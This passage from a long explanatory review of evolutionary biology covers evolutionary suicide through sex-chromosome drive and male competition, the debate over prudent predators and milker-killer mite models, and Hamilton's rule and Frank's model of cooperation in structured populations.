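In the fly and mosquito cages, selection caused extinction. The drivers spread because they left more copies of themselves than the normal chromosomes did, and as they spread, the populations ran out of fertile females and died out. But researchers assembled and released these drivers, so the experiments can't show how often similar ones arise in nature or how far they would spread outdoors. In 2024, *Gene drive and genetic sex conversion in the global agricultural pest* noted that nobody had yet tested a gene drive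 in the field.

### What holds natural drivers back

Many natural drivers on sex chromosomes persist at low, stable frequencies, according to Holman, Price and colleagues (2015) in *Coevolutionary dynamics of polyandry and sex‐linked meiotic drive*. Theory predicts that they should instead take over and cause extinction.

The fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* can carry a driving X chromosome, which destroys a male's Y-bearing sperm and leaves him with only daughters. The University of Exeter reported that this naturally occurring chromosome drove laboratory populations extinct in nine generations when researchers imposed an artificial limit of one mating per female. *Polyandry prevents extinction* (2010) showed that populations were protected if females mated with several males. A male that destroys half of his sperm is at a disadvantage when the rest must compete with another male's.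 In *An X-linked meiotic drive allele has strong, recessive fitness costs*, Larner, Price and colleagues (2019) found something else that limits the driver's spread in this species. Females with two copies of the driving X have much lower fitness, and they become more common as the driver spreads.

Hamilton had foreseen two other ways for a population to survive. When a driving Y makes daughters scarce, selection favours any mutation on another chromosome that restores them, by Fisher's argument, so suppressors should spread. And if animals mate only with their neighbours, a driving Y wipes out the local population, and normal individuals from the surrounding area can move in.

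A driver may also be too weak to cause extinction. In *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, Meng and Yamashita (2025) studied *Stellate*, an X-chromosome gene in the common laboratory fruit fly. Small RNA molecules from the Y chromosome normally silence this gene. When it is moderately active, its protein kills developing sperm, most of them Y-bearing. Yet in earlier studies, only 60 to 80% of the offspring were female.

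Meng and Yamashita traced this weakness to the two cell divisions that produce sperm. The first separates the X from the Y, and the protein usually ends up on the Y's side. In the second division, the protein usually goes to only one of the two new cells, so about half of the Y-bearing sperm survive. The most likely result is two X-bearing sperm for each Y-bearing one.

Their model of the consequences uses Hamilton's assumptions. A male can fertilise at most two females, each of which has two offspring, so he can father at most four. The population must therefore shrink if fewer than a quarter of its members are male. A driving X that gets into more than 75% of sperm eventually pushes the share of males below a quarter, while a weaker one can take over without causing extinction. *Stellate* averaged 73%, with a range from 56 to 82%, which puts the average just under the 75% limit, although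 the limit rises if males can fertilise more females.

The study explains how *Stellate* stays weak, but not why it evolved that way. Populations with a stronger version may have died out, or the protein may behave like this for unrelated reasons.

Simoni and colleagues cite one apparent collapse in the wild, in which a Washington State population of another fruit fly, *Drosophila neotestacea*, crashed after a driving X chromosome left it with only females. This is the closest natural parallel to the cage experiments.

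### When competition for mates harms females

Males can also father a larger share of the next generation by fighting rivals or pressing females to mate. If females die or lay fewer eggs as a result, the population produces fewer offspring.

Le Galliard, Fitze and colleagues (2005), in *Sex ratio bias, male aggression, and population collapse in lizards*, changed the ratio of males to females in experimental populations of the common lizard. Where males outnumbered females, they courted them and tried to mate with them so persistently that the females' survival and fecundity fell sharply. Each female's death left a still larger share of males and exposed the remaining females to more aggression. Many biologists had expected surplus males to die or leave, which would have restored the balance.

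BioEd Online reported that the researchers calculated this feedback would eventually drive the population extinct. The extinction was a projection, and the experimenters had created the surplus of males. The males' aggression had presumably evolved long before, so the experiment shows that this aggression is dangerous when males are too common, but doesn't show selection making it worse.

*Sex Ratio Bias Triggers Demographic Suicide in a Dense Tortoise Population* describes a similar spiral in the wild, driven by coercive mating and again triggered by a skewed sex ratio rather than the spread of a new trait.

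Fossils record actual extinctions but provide less evidence of their causes. Ostracods are tiny crustaceans with two-part shells. In one large group, males have longer shells than females, to make room for a sperm pump and large copulatory organs. Palaeontologists can therefore estimate from fossil shells how heavily the males of each species invested in reproduction. Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018) did this for Late Cretaceous species in *High Male Sexual Investment As a Driver of Extinction in Fossil Ostracods*. According to Nature Asia, the sample was 93 species that lived in what is now eastern Mississippi between about 84 and 66 million years ago. Estimated extinction rates were ten times higher in the species with the highest male investment than in those with the lowest.

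Competition among males probably produced those large organs, but we can't tell from the shells what killed the species. Resources that go into sperm pumps cannot go into survival, so species that invested heavily may have been less able to withstand some outside change. They may also have differed from the others in ways that fossils don't preserve. Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods*, found that very high male investment became rarer across the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, but so did very low investment. The shift away from high investment came largely from evolution within the genera that survived.

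Mites allow tighter experimental control. In the soil mite *Sancassania berlesei*, some males, called fighters, use a thickened third pair of legs to kill rivals and sometimes females. Other males, called scramblers, lack these thickened legs. Pandey, Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual Selection Associated With an Aggressive Male Phenotype Reduces Population Size*, set up 16 populations, half with enough food for about 150 adults and half for about 40. They then replaced newly emerged males so that each population had either fighters or scramblers. Populations with fighters were smaller and less stable, and they recovered only partly after 90 hours at 40°C. Body size may explain part of the difference, because the introduced fighters were better fed and larger than the males already there.

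In *Fighting Through the Heat*, Porwal, Parrett and colleagues (2025) followed the same species for eight generations and got a different result. They exposed some populations to chemical signals from crowded colonies, which reduced the share of males that became fighters from about 64% to 40%. Thirty populations then went through repeated heatwaves. At first survival was lower where fighters were more common, but this difference disappeared by the last generation. Three populations died out, all among the 15 with fewer fighters. This is weak evidence that fighters protect a population, because three extinctions would all fall in the same group about 22% of the time if both groups faced the same risk.

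In both experiments the researchers, not selection, determined how common fighters were. Porwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Łukasiewicz and colleagues that came closer to testing whether selection can destroy a population. It used lines of another mite, *Rhizoglyphus robini*, that researchers had bred for or against armed males. As the temperature gradually rose, lines in which nearly all males were armed were more likely to die out. However, the selection was artificial, and the extinctions occurred under heat stress.

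Competition among males can also make a population safer. Males weakened by harmful mutations are likely to lose the contest for mates, so they pass fewer of those mutations to the next generation. This does the population little harm, since other males can fertilise the eggs. Pointer, Nash and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity*, looked for this effect in six small laboratory lines of flour beetles after 156 generations. In some lines five males competed for each female, while in others each female had a single male.

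The researchers sequenced the genomes of 84 beetles. Lines with competition carried fewer mutations likely to damage proteins, but had as much genetic diversity overall. In an earlier experiment, researchers had forced families from the same lines to inbreed, which exposes harmful mutations that a second, healthy copy of a gene would mask. Families from lines with fewer harmful mutations tended to survive longer. The number of mutations predicted extinction better than the mating regime did, although six lines are too few to separate the two with confidence. The benefit may be smaller in large populations, where inbreeding exposes fewer harmful mutations.

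Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, offer one explanation for these conflicting results. They modelled a population in a changing environment, where a trait's success also depends on how common it is. Such selection helps the population survive if it favours the same traits as the new conditions do. If it favours different traits, the population adapts more slowly and can tolerate less change, which happened under most scenarios of environmental change in the model. The beetles seem to fit the first case, since males with fewer harmful mutations probably compete better and also leave healthier offspring. Burdensome weapons in a warming environment may fit the second.

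### Selection among the cells of a body

Cancer is the most familiar example of selection that ends in collapse, although the population that dies out is one body's cells rather than a group of people. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* (Kareva, 2011) describes cancer as a long evolutionary process within one person. Mutant cells that outgrow their neighbours can keep spreading until the body dies. The cancer then dies too, unless it is one of the few that can pass from one animal to another.

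Kareva also modelled a population of cells that poisons itself. Many cancer cells break down sugar without using oxygen. This yields about 2 units of usable energy from each glucose molecule, instead of about 30, and releases lactic acid that can harm other cells. In the model, the cell population grows until about 10% of it uses this method. The acid then kills cells faster than they can divide, and the population collapses. Kareva calls this evolutionary suicide, but calculated it from chosen values and did not observe it in a real tumour.

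### Why confirmed cases are scarce

Hamilton argued that driving Y chromosomes should be especially hard to find because they would destroy their populations so quickly. By 1967 biologists had reported several driving X chromosomes but only one probable driving Y, in the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, where other genes seemed to restrain it.

The same pattern would appear if driving Y chromosomes rarely arose. The Y has few active genes, and in most insects the sex chromosomes shut down while sperm are forming. According to Simoni and colleagues, this shutdown prevents their X-cutting enzyme from working when its gene is on the Y. Hamilton suggested that past drivers may help explain why the Y is so inactive, since selection would have favoured mutations that silenced them. Even if he was right, we can't infer from the inactivity how many populations those drivers destroyed.

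It can be hard to tell cause from effect in a declining population that has not yet died out. Small and shrinking bird populations often have too many males, which may be a result of the decline rather than evidence of the same feedback as in the lizards. *Causes and consequences of spatial variation in sex ratios* found that willow warblers have a surplus of males mainly where their numbers are low, and that such places are becoming more common, probably because of habitat fragmentation.

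Even a well-documented laboratory extinction can be misleading. Richard Lenski and colleagues have kept 12 populations of *E. coli* in flasks, with glucose as their main food. After more than 30,000 generations, some bacteria in one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which was also in the flask. Bacteria without this ability coexisted with them for more than 10,000 generations, partly by consuming substances that the citrate users released, but disappeared between generations 43,500 and 44,000.

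Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, at first suspected that the citrate users had driven the other type extinct. The citrate users were more numerous and mutated faster, so they might have evolved to take more of the glucose or to release less food. Chance seemed unable to explain the loss. The researchers moved 1% of the bacteria to a fresh flask each day, and with more than 10 million cells of the vanished type present, the probability of moving none of them was less than 1 in 10^43,000.

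The researchers had frozen samples of the population, so they could repeat the episode. Beneficial mutations in this experiment take hundreds of generations to spread, so if a better citrate user had caused the extinction, it should already have been well established in the sample from generation 43,500. Turner and colleagues started 20 populations from that sample and 20 from generation 40,000, then ran each for 500 generations. The bacteria that could not use citrate survived in all 40.

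The researchers also added bacteria of the lost type to populations from after the extinction. The added bacteria multiplied and established themselves even when they started at about 0.001% of the cells, including in a population from generation 50,000. Turner and colleagues concluded that a rare mishap, perhaps soap residue in a flask, had probably killed the original ones. Even if competition from the citrate users had caused the loss, it would not have been evolutionary suicide, because the population as a whole survived. Without the frozen samples, however, that competition would have remained the most plausible explanation.

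## Do predators evolve to spare their prey?

Biologists have confirmed few cases of evolutionary suicide, and one suggested reason is that predators evolve to take less prey than they could. Most evolutionary biologists rejected this idea in the 1960s and 1970s, because a greedier individual would outbreed its restrained neighbours. Later models showed that restraint can still evolve if predators live in scattered groups and greedy lineages run out of food before they can spread. The evidence that this happens in the wild is much weaker than the theoretical support for it.

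### Wynne-Edwards and his critics

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own numbers for the good of the group. He thought that territories, dominance hierarchies and mass displays, such as the evening flights of starlings, let animals gauge how crowded they are. When food couldn't support more young, some would hold back from breeding. Groups that failed to do this would exhaust their food and die out, and restrained groups would replace them.

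The ornithologist David Lack explained the same restraint by individual advantage: birds that lay a moderate number of eggs leave the most surviving young. Hardin used the same argument to exempt birds from the tragedy of the commons. In 1966 George Williams generalized the criticism. He argued that a trait may benefit a group without having evolved for that reason, and that biologists should not invoke group selection where individual selection is enough to explain the trait.

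In 1964, John Maynard Smith used an imaginary species of mouse that lives in haystacks to ask when group selection could work. One fertilised female founds each colony. Her descendants breed there for a few generations, then scatter, mate and found new colonies. A colony of timid mice sends out more emigrants than a colony of aggressive ones, but in any colony that contains both, the aggressive mice take over. Timidity therefore survives only if enough colonies contain no aggressive mice. Maynard Smith doubted that many real species met this condition.

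### Slobodkin's prudent predators

The ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin had meanwhile proposed that predators are prudent, meaning that they manage their prey well. Field studies had estimated how much of the energy that prey take in reaches the animals that eat them. This share was close to the most that an experimenter could harvest from grazers in the laboratory, so wild predators seemed to do about as well as a careful farmer.

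Maynard Smith and Montgomery Slatkin objected in 1973 that such prudence would have to evolve by group selection. Slobodkin replied the following year that group selection was unnecessary, because a predator can seem prudent while simply catching whatever it can. Predators mostly take the old, the sick and the very young, which are easiest to catch. An animal past breeding age will leave no more offspring, so its death does the prey population almost no harm. Prey evolution strengthens this pattern, because selection for speed or vigilance is strongest at the ages when a survivor has the most offspring still to come. The animals that remain easy to catch are therefore the ones whose deaths harm the population least.

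This explains why a predator can kill many animals and do little damage, but not why predators don't get better at catching healthy adults. A mutant that could do so would eat more than its rivals. According to *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg, 2022), overexploitation is less severe in models that divide a population by age or stage, but it still occurs.

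The prey might evolve faster than their predators. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called this the life-dinner principle. A rabbit that gets caught loses its life, while a fox that fails to catch it loses only a meal, so selection should act more strongly on rabbits. But Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg cite studies of food webs in which the traits that determine who eats whom changed much more slowly in prey than in their consumers.

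Some restraint benefits the individual predator. A predator that defends a territory gains by leaving some prey to breed, because it will eat next year's prey itself, like Lloyd's farmer with his own fenced field. The risk of injury from chasing a dangerous animal may outweigh the value of the meal, and a predator gains less from each extra kill as it fills up. Many predators also hunt less when others are near, partly because they spend time avoiding or fighting one another. All of these effects can protect prey without group selection. They matter less for a small predator with no territory, whose grandchildren may have to live on the prey it leaves.

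### Milkers and killers

*The milker-killer dilemma in spatially structured predator-prey interactions* (Van Baalen and Sabelis, 1995) analysed restraint in predators such as *Phytoseiulus persimilis*, a mite that hunts plant-eating spider mites. It can wipe out the prey on one plant, after which its offspring must drift on the wind to another. A killer stays until the prey are gone, while a milker may leave at any time, and each early departure gives the remaining prey longer to multiply.

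Suppose that prey on a patch grow at a rate of 0.2, each predator removes 1 prey animal per unit of time, and predators multiply at 0.3 and emigrate early at rate *m*. With *N* prey and *P* predators,

d*N*/d*t* = 0.2*N* − *P*

d*P*/d*t* = (0.3 − *m*)*P*

A patch starts with 100 prey and one founding predator. Killers never leave early, so *m* is 0 and their number at time *t* is *e*^(0.3*t*). The number of prey is 110*e*^(0.2*t*) − 10*e*^(0.3*t*), which reaches zero when *e*^(0.1*t*) = 11, at about time 24. The patch then holds 11³ = 1,331 killers, and all of them disperse.

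Milkers emigrate at a rate of 0.05, so their number on the patch grows at only 0.25. The number of prey is 120*e*^(0.2*t*) − 20*e*^(0.25*t*), which reaches zero when *e*^(0.05*t*) = 6, at about time 36. By then 1,555 milkers have left and 6⁵ = 7,776 remain, so about 9,300 disperse from the patch in all. Even this low emigration rate has a large effect, because the spared prey breed. The prey peak at nearly 13,000 with milkers, compared with about 2,000 with killers.

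When one founder of each type starts on the same patch, the prey run out at about time 20, sooner than with either founder alone. The killer line then has about 425 members. The milker line has 186, with 155 on the patch and 31 that have already left. Killers have eaten most of the prey that the milkers spared.

It would be easy to conclude that milkers lose whenever patches are shared, but selection depends on how many dispersers each type sends out across all patches. The same equations give these totals when all founders arrive together:

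| Founders on the patch | Dispersers per killer founder | Dispersers per milker founder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 killer | 1,331 | – |
| 1 milker | – | 9,331 |
| 2 killers | 216 | – |
| 1 killer and 1 milker | 425 | 186 |
| 2 milkers | – | 630 |
| 3 killers | 81 | – |
| 1 killer and 2 milkers | 172 | 87 |
| 3 milkers | – | 162 |

If every patch has one founder, milkers win easily. If every patch has two, whichever type is already common stays common. When nearly all predators are milkers, a typical milker shares its patch with another milker and sends out 630 dispersers. A rare killer sends out 425, which is more than the milker sharing its patch but fewer than a typical milker, so killers can't invade. Milkers can't invade a population of killers either, because a rare milker sends out 186 dispersers and a typical killer sends out 216.

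With three founders, a rare killer gets 172 and a typical milker 162, so killers spread. These thresholds apply only to the rates chosen here and to founders that arrive at random, but they show why the number of founders matters. A milker's restraint helps milkers spread if its own descendants, or other milkers, eat the prey it leaves behind. As the number of unrelated founders in a patch rises, more of that prey goes to whichever predators eat fastest.

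### Predators in space

In *Evolutionary dynamics of prey exploitation in a metapopulation of predators*, Pels, de Roos and Sabelis (2002) simulated many such patches, which predators reached by chance. They let one predator trait evolve at a time. When the trait was the emigration rate or the rate of eating prey, predators evolved restraint and both species survived. When it was the efficiency with which predators turn prey into offspring, the whole system always went extinct. Restraint could therefore evolve only if something else limited that efficiency, and it was more likely to evolve through emigration than through eating less.

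Restraint also evolved in models that divided space into patches less sharply. Goodnight, Rauch and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution in spatial predator-prey models and the "prudent predator"*, reviewed simulations in which greedy variants repeatedly arose, exhausted the prey around them and died out locally. A greedy variant can thus look successful for several generations. In Rauch, Sayama and Bar-Yam's *Relationship between Measures of Fitness and Time Scale in Evolution*, a predator's average number of offspring did not predict which type would win. Predicting the winner requires counting later descendants too, because they inherit both the greed and the shortage of nearby prey.

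Most of this early work concerned pathogens, as Messinger and Ostling (2008) noted in *The effect of spatial structure on the evolution of predator-prey interactions*. A predator may escape the consequences of depleting its prey more easily than a pathogen can, because it can move elsewhere. Spatial structure also gave less protection in larger communities. In *Can spatial structure promote the evolutionary stability of food webs?*, a model with one predator and one prey species was stable, but three-species food chains and five-species webs were not, even with spatial structure. The three-species chains shrank to a single predator and its prey.

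Models with one prey species have another weakness. They predict that prey will crash and recover in one place after another, but clear examples are few, and ecologists treat them as curiosities. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg therefore modelled predators that eat many species. In their model, new prey and predator species keep arriving in a habitat patch. Each new predator inherits its overall attack rate from a predator already established there, with some random change.

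A high attack rate helps a newly arrived predator get established because it can live on whatever prey it finds. It then eats its best prey species to local extinction. A predator with only one kind of prey would then starve, but this one survives on species it catches less well. It is now no better fed than a less aggressive predator, and it competes more heavily with other predators for the remaining prey. The next competitor to arrive is therefore more likely to eliminate it. Aggressive predators colonise more readily, but their populations don't last as long and so have less time to send out colonists.

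The model settled at the same attack rate from starting rates that differed a hundredfold. A predator arriving with all the prey to itself would leave the equivalent of about 17 offspring in the full model and 7 in a simplified one. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg describe this as not much more than the one needed for replacement, which understates the full model's result.

The result also depends on mutation. In the model, about 80% of mutations lower the attack rate, on the reasonable assumption that random changes usually damage a complex trait. Without this bias, the attack rate would settle so high that prey species would dwindle and every predator would eventually disappear. Populations that overhunt die out sooner, but in this model that prevents evolutionary suicide only when combined with a steady supply of mutations that make predators worse hunters.

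### Early and late leavers among mites

Kokko and Heubel (2011) wrote in *Prudent males, group adaptation, and the tragedy of the commons* that concrete examples of restraint were still scarce, with microbes perhaps the best exception. Among predators, researchers have looked most closely at the mites that inspired the milker-killer model. In 1999 Pels and Sabelis compared two lines of *P. persimilis* from Sicily, each descended from one female. The line from the coast, where populations were well connected, left when the prey were nearly or completely gone, while the line from an isolated inland population left much earlier. This fits the theory, but Pels and Sabelis had picked these two lines because they were the most extreme in the sample.

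Revynthi, Egas and colleagues (2018), in *Prey exploitation and dispersal strategies vary among natural populations*, collected predatory mites from 11 places along the coasts of Turkey and Sicily. They put one female at a time on a rose leaf infested with spider mites, inside a small wind tunnel, and counted the predators that blew off each day. Four Turkish populations tended to leave early and three Sicilian ones late, but none behaved as a pure milker or killer. Populations that left earlier did not make their prey last longer or send out more dispersers, although the model predicts both. Even they may have left too late to have these effects, since all the populations began to disperse when the prey were nearly gone. The longer the researchers had kept three of the Turkish populations in the laboratory, the later those populations left, which suggests that crowded cultures had selected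 for killers.

A selection experiment gave clearer results. Revynthi, Verkleij and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial selection for timing of dispersal in predatory mites*, mixed the 11 populations and bred one line from the first mites to blow off a leaf and another from the last. After six rounds of selection, the two lines dispersed at different times. The researchers then placed single females on separate leaves, eight for each line. On the early leavers' leaves, prey survived longer and more predators dispersed in total.

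The experiment shows that mites can inherit a tendency to leave early and that a group of early leavers can be more productive. But it used only one line of each kind, so another inherited difference, such as more efficient conversion of prey into eggs, could have contributed to the higher productivity. Each founder also had a leaf to herself, which is when milkers should do best. The researchers did not test what happens when the two lines share a leaf, or whether isolation makes early leaving evolve.

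Other experiments with the same two species show that isolation matters for survival. According to Revynthi and colleagues, the whole system went extinct when mites could walk freely between patches and persisted only when walking was severely limited.

### Bacteria, invaders and plankton

Nahum, Harding and Kerr, in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, saw restraint evolve among three competing strains of *E. coli*. One strain makes a toxin, one is sensitive to it and one is resistant. The toxin kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the toxin producer. A resistant strain that grows faster harms itself in the long run because it displaces the producers that kill the sensitive cells, and the sensitive cells then displace it.

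The researchers grew the bacteria in plates of 96 wells and moved some cells between wells every 12 hours. When all three strains were present and cells could move only to neighbouring wells, resistant cells ended up as weaker competitors than when cells could move anywhere or the resistant strain lived alone. The resistant cells had divided about as often in all three conditions, so less time to evolve does not explain the difference. This is good evidence that limited movement can favour slower growth, but the bacteria were competitors rather than predators and prey.

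Evidence from wild predators is indirect. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg point to invasive species that multiplied, depleted their prey and later declined. North American signal crayfish thrived in most of 44 Swedish lakes where people had introduced them, but 41% of the populations collapsed after an average of about 11 years. Argentine ants had vanished from 40% of 150 sites in New Zealand. Lionfish in the northern Gulf of Mexico declined by more than three-quarters between 2017 and 2019. These delays fit the idea that a predator population weakens itself by overeating its prey and then collapses from another cause.

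These cases also fit other explanations. A skin disease struck the lionfish just before their decline, although the decline continued after the disease peaked. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg chose the cases as illustrations, and showing that the pattern is common would require a systematic count of invasions. Even then, the crashes would show that greedy newcomers often fail, not that native predators have evolved to be less greedy.

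Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg also find that marine plankton need about as much food as is available. They take this as a sign of prudence, because a greedier animal could survive on far less. But the two amounts would also match if a greedy consumer ate its food down to the lowest level it can live on, as under Tilman's rule. A comparison between habitats is more telling. Freshwater water fleas filter food at about a tenth of the rate of marine copepods, which live in a similar way but usually have less food. Restraint could explain this, but so could the fact that an animal surrounded by food has little reason to spend energy on a more powerful filter.

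### What biologists still dispute

The original objection to prudent predators, that their evolution requires group selection, has lost some of its force. Many theorists now regard group selection and kin selection, which tracks benefits to relatives, as two ways of doing the same calculation. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg note that the two methods give the same answer where both apply. Goodnight and colleagues argue that neither can describe how restraint evolves in their spatial models. On either view, biologists have to ask whether greedy predators usually suffer from the prey shortages they cause, and can't dismiss prudence merely by calling it group selection.

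Many scientists remain sceptical of both group selection and prudent predation, as Rossberg acknowledges in The Conversation's *Animals have evolved to avoid overexploiting their resources*. He suggests that Cold War hostility to communism may have influenced the early criticism, but the critics' argument about greedy mutants is still sound for a well-mixed population.

Sceptics can also explain moderate predation without assuming restraint. Many ecological models assume that a higher attack rate has physical drawbacks, which limit it before the prey collapse. *Prey diversity constrains the adaptive potential of predator foraging traits* (2022) offers another explanation, that selection for better hunting is weaker where prey are diverse. Predators may then stay moderate because they gain little by improving.

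Revynthi and colleagues suggest competing the two selected lines of mites against each other, which could help to separate these ideas. If restraint depends on who shares the prey, mites that leave early should spread when each leaf has a single founder and become rarer as the number of unrelated founders rises. If physical costs or prey diversity explain the predators' moderation, the number of founders should make little difference.

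## When does population structure favour restraint?

Population structure favours restraint when the individuals that benefit from restraint tend to have inherited it too, and when groups that hold back leave more descendants than groups that don't. Selection therefore favours restraint in a milker that has a patch to itself, but not in one that shares the patch with many unrelated founders. W. D. Hamilton published a rule for such cases in 1964, and biologists have since tested the idea on viruses and bacteria.

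### Hamilton's rule and Frank's model

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours an act that helps others if

*rb* − *c* > 0

Here *c* is the number of offspring the actor gives up, *b* is the number the recipients gain, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Full siblings in most animals have a relatedness of 0.5, so selection favours giving up one offspring if a sibling gains more than two. With restraint, *c* is the number of offspring an individual gives up by taking less of the resource, and *b* is the number others gain from what it leaves.

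Frank (2011), in *Demography and the tragedy of the commons*, stresses that relatedness, *r*, measures how strongly individuals resemble those they interact with, whatever the reason for the resemblance. Bacteria that can't recognise kin still have a high *r* if they stay where they were born, because most of their neighbours are then copies of themselves.

Frank applies the rule to a population divided into many groups. A group might be the bacteria that infect one host, for example, each of which can secrete a molecule that weakens the host's defences. Every member of the group benefits from the molecule, but secreting it slows the secretor's growth. Let *z* be an individual's selfishness, from 0 to 1, and let *Z* be the average selfishness of its group. The individual's success is

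*w* = (*z*/*Z*)(1 − *Z*)

The first factor is the individual's share of the group's output, which is larger if the individual is more selfish than the group average. The second is the group's total output, which falls as average selfishness rises.

A small increase in an individual's selfishness has two effects. It raises the individual's share, which adds to its success at a rate of (1 − *Z*)/*Z*. But selfish individuals also tend to be in selfish groups, so for each unit of extra selfishness the group average is higher by *r*. A higher average lowers the success of a typical member at a rate of 1/*Z*. Selection stops changing the trait when the gain equals the loss:

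(1 − *Z*)/*Z* = *r*/*Z*, so *Z* = 1 − *r*

Selfishness therefore settles at 1 − *r*, and the group's output, 1 − *Z*, equals *r*.

| Relatedness *r* | Example of such a group | Selfishness | Output, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A very large group of strangers | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Ten strangers | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | Two strangers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Genetically identical individuals | 0 | 1 |

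Ten strangers have a relatedness of 0.1 because Frank's *r* compares an individual with its whole group, including itself, and each member makes up a tenth of the group's average. The exact outputs depend on his assumption that a completely selfish group produces nothing.

The result also depends on there being many groups. In a single closed group, the factor 1 − *Z* is the same for every individual, so it cancels when we compare them. Only *z*/*Z* remains, so any individual more selfish than average has more offspring than average. If the average is 0.5, an individual with a selfishness of 0.6 has 1.2 times as many offspring as the average member. If the average has reached 0.98, the group produces only 2% of what it could, yet an individual at 0.99 still has about 1% more offspring than average. Its descendants take over and halve the group's output.

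Close kinship among the members would not prevent this, because relatedness is measured relative to the whole population, and in a single closed group the other members are the population. When there are many groups, more productive ones outcompete a selfish group, but a single group has no competitors, however little it produces.

### Groups that must survive to reproduce

In the basic model, cooperation affects only what a group produces now. Frank extends the model to colonies that must grow for several generations before they send out migrants, and that survive better when they are larger. Cooperation in a young colony then also makes the colony more likely to survive long enough to send out migrants.

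If *γ* measures how strongly present cooperation improves the colony's later survival, and *r* is relatedness, the ratio of cooperation to selfishness that selection favours changes from *r* : (1 − *r*) to *r*(1 + *γ*) : (1 − *r*). In a colony that grows for ten generations, with a relatedness of 0.1 and survival proportional to size, *γ* is 9 in the first generation. Selection then favours a cooperation level of 0.53, compared with 0.1 if cooperation had no effect on later survival. By the sixth generation, *γ* has fallen to 4 and the favoured level to 0.36. When the colony is fully grown, *γ* is zero and the favoured level is 0.1.

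Weakly related individuals can thus cooperate a great deal if their group would otherwise not last long. But the survival benefit multiplies *r*, so it has no effect when *r* is zero. Frank also warns that a selfish mutant can arise inside a group and spread quickly, even if it ruins the group and leaves few descendants in the long run. Large microbial colonies that last for many generations are especially vulnerable because mutations have many chances to arise in them.

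### Kin selection and group selection

Frank's model can be read as either kin selection or group selection. In pairs of strangers, selfishness settles at 0.5 and everyone's success is 0.5. If a mutant with a selfishness of 0.6 joins a partner at 0.5, the pair's average rises to 0.55. The mutant's success is then (0.6/0.55) × 0.45, or 0.491, and its partner's is 0.409.

In group-selection terms, the mutant beats its partner, but their pair produces 10% less than other pairs, and this loss outweighs the mutant's advantage. In kin-selection terms, the mutant gains a larger share but bears part of the damage itself, because it makes up half of its group. Both descriptions use the same numbers, and in both the mutant does worse than the 0.5 that individuals in other pairs achieve.

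Both methods also use *r* to measure population structure. When *r* is 1, members of each group are identical, so all the variation in selfishness lies between groups. When *r* is 0, groups are alike on average, so selection can act only on differences within them.

Theorists disagree about how far the equivalence extends. In The Scientist's *Going against the group*, van Veelen saw "no proof that there's equivalence" and argued that the two methods diverge when individuals affect one another's fitness in complicated ways. Such cases are harder because, if an act helps only when several others do the same, *b* is no longer a single number that can go into Hamilton's rule. Lehmann called van Veelen's argument "just not true" and maintained that the mathematics still matches.

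Researchers also dispute what counts as an adaptation of a group. Several writers had taken two experiments on viruses, one in bacteria and one in moths, as proof that Wynne-Edwards was right and that groups evolve restraint for their own good. Wild, Gardner and West (2009), in *Adaptation and the evolution of parasite virulence in a connected world*, replied that selection on individuals and their relatives fully explains the results. They accept that selection can act between groups but deny that this makes the group an adaptive unit, since they expect groups to evolve traits that maximise the group's success only if the members have no conflict of interest. The parasites in these experiments had such a conflict, because a more exploitative variant could displace its neighbours. Wild and colleagues have the stronger argument about the word "adaptation", but accepting it doesn't change the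 prediction that limited movement favours restraint.

### When neighbouring kin compete

When individuals don't move far, they live among relatives, which should favour cooperation. But living near relatives also means competing with them, which can cancel the benefit.

Suppose that a helper gives up *c* offspring so that its neighbours can have *b* more. All the young stay in the neighbourhood, which has a fixed number of places. The extra *b* − *c* young then displace the same number of other local young, who are as closely related to the helper as those it helped. The helper's net gain is

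*rb* − *c* − *r*(*b* − *c*) = −*c*(1 − *r*)

This is negative unless the neighbours are identical. With *r* = 0.5, *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, Hamilton's rule without local competition gives a gain of 1. With local competition, the same act produces a loss of 0.5, however large *b* is. The result changes if the extra young can move to empty places elsewhere, because they then displace no relatives.

Kin competition affects parasites differently, because a restrained parasite produces fewer offspring and so adds fewer competitors to its own neighbourhood. Wild and colleagues modelled a parasite in a population divided into patches, each with room for a few hosts. In their model, a parasite that grows faster infects more new hosts but kills its current host sooner.

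Wild and colleagues found three reasons why limited dispersal favours slower growth. Offspring that stay at home are worth less than offspring that reach a patch with fewer parasites. Offspring that stay use up nearby hosts that the parent could have infected, which is known as self-shading. They also use up hosts that the parent's relatives could have infected, which Wild and colleagues call kin shading.

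A fourth effect usually works in the other direction. When a parasite kills its host, it dies too, which removes a competitor and clears a space that a healthy newborn host can fill. Both benefit the parasite's relatives, so limited dispersal also favours greater harm to some extent. In the numerical results, this effect was never large enough to outweigh the other three, so parasites evolved to be less harmful when they dispersed less. The reduction was no more than about 30% in the cases that Wild and colleagues plotted.

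### Viruses with near and distant hosts

In the bacterial experiment, published in 2006, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew the bacterium *E. coli* and T4, a phage that kills it, in large networks of small, separate cultures. In some networks they moved bacteria and phages only between neighbouring cultures, and in others between any two. Phages regularly wiped out the bacteria in a culture and then had nothing to infect, so both species depended on migration to recolonise the cultures they had lost.

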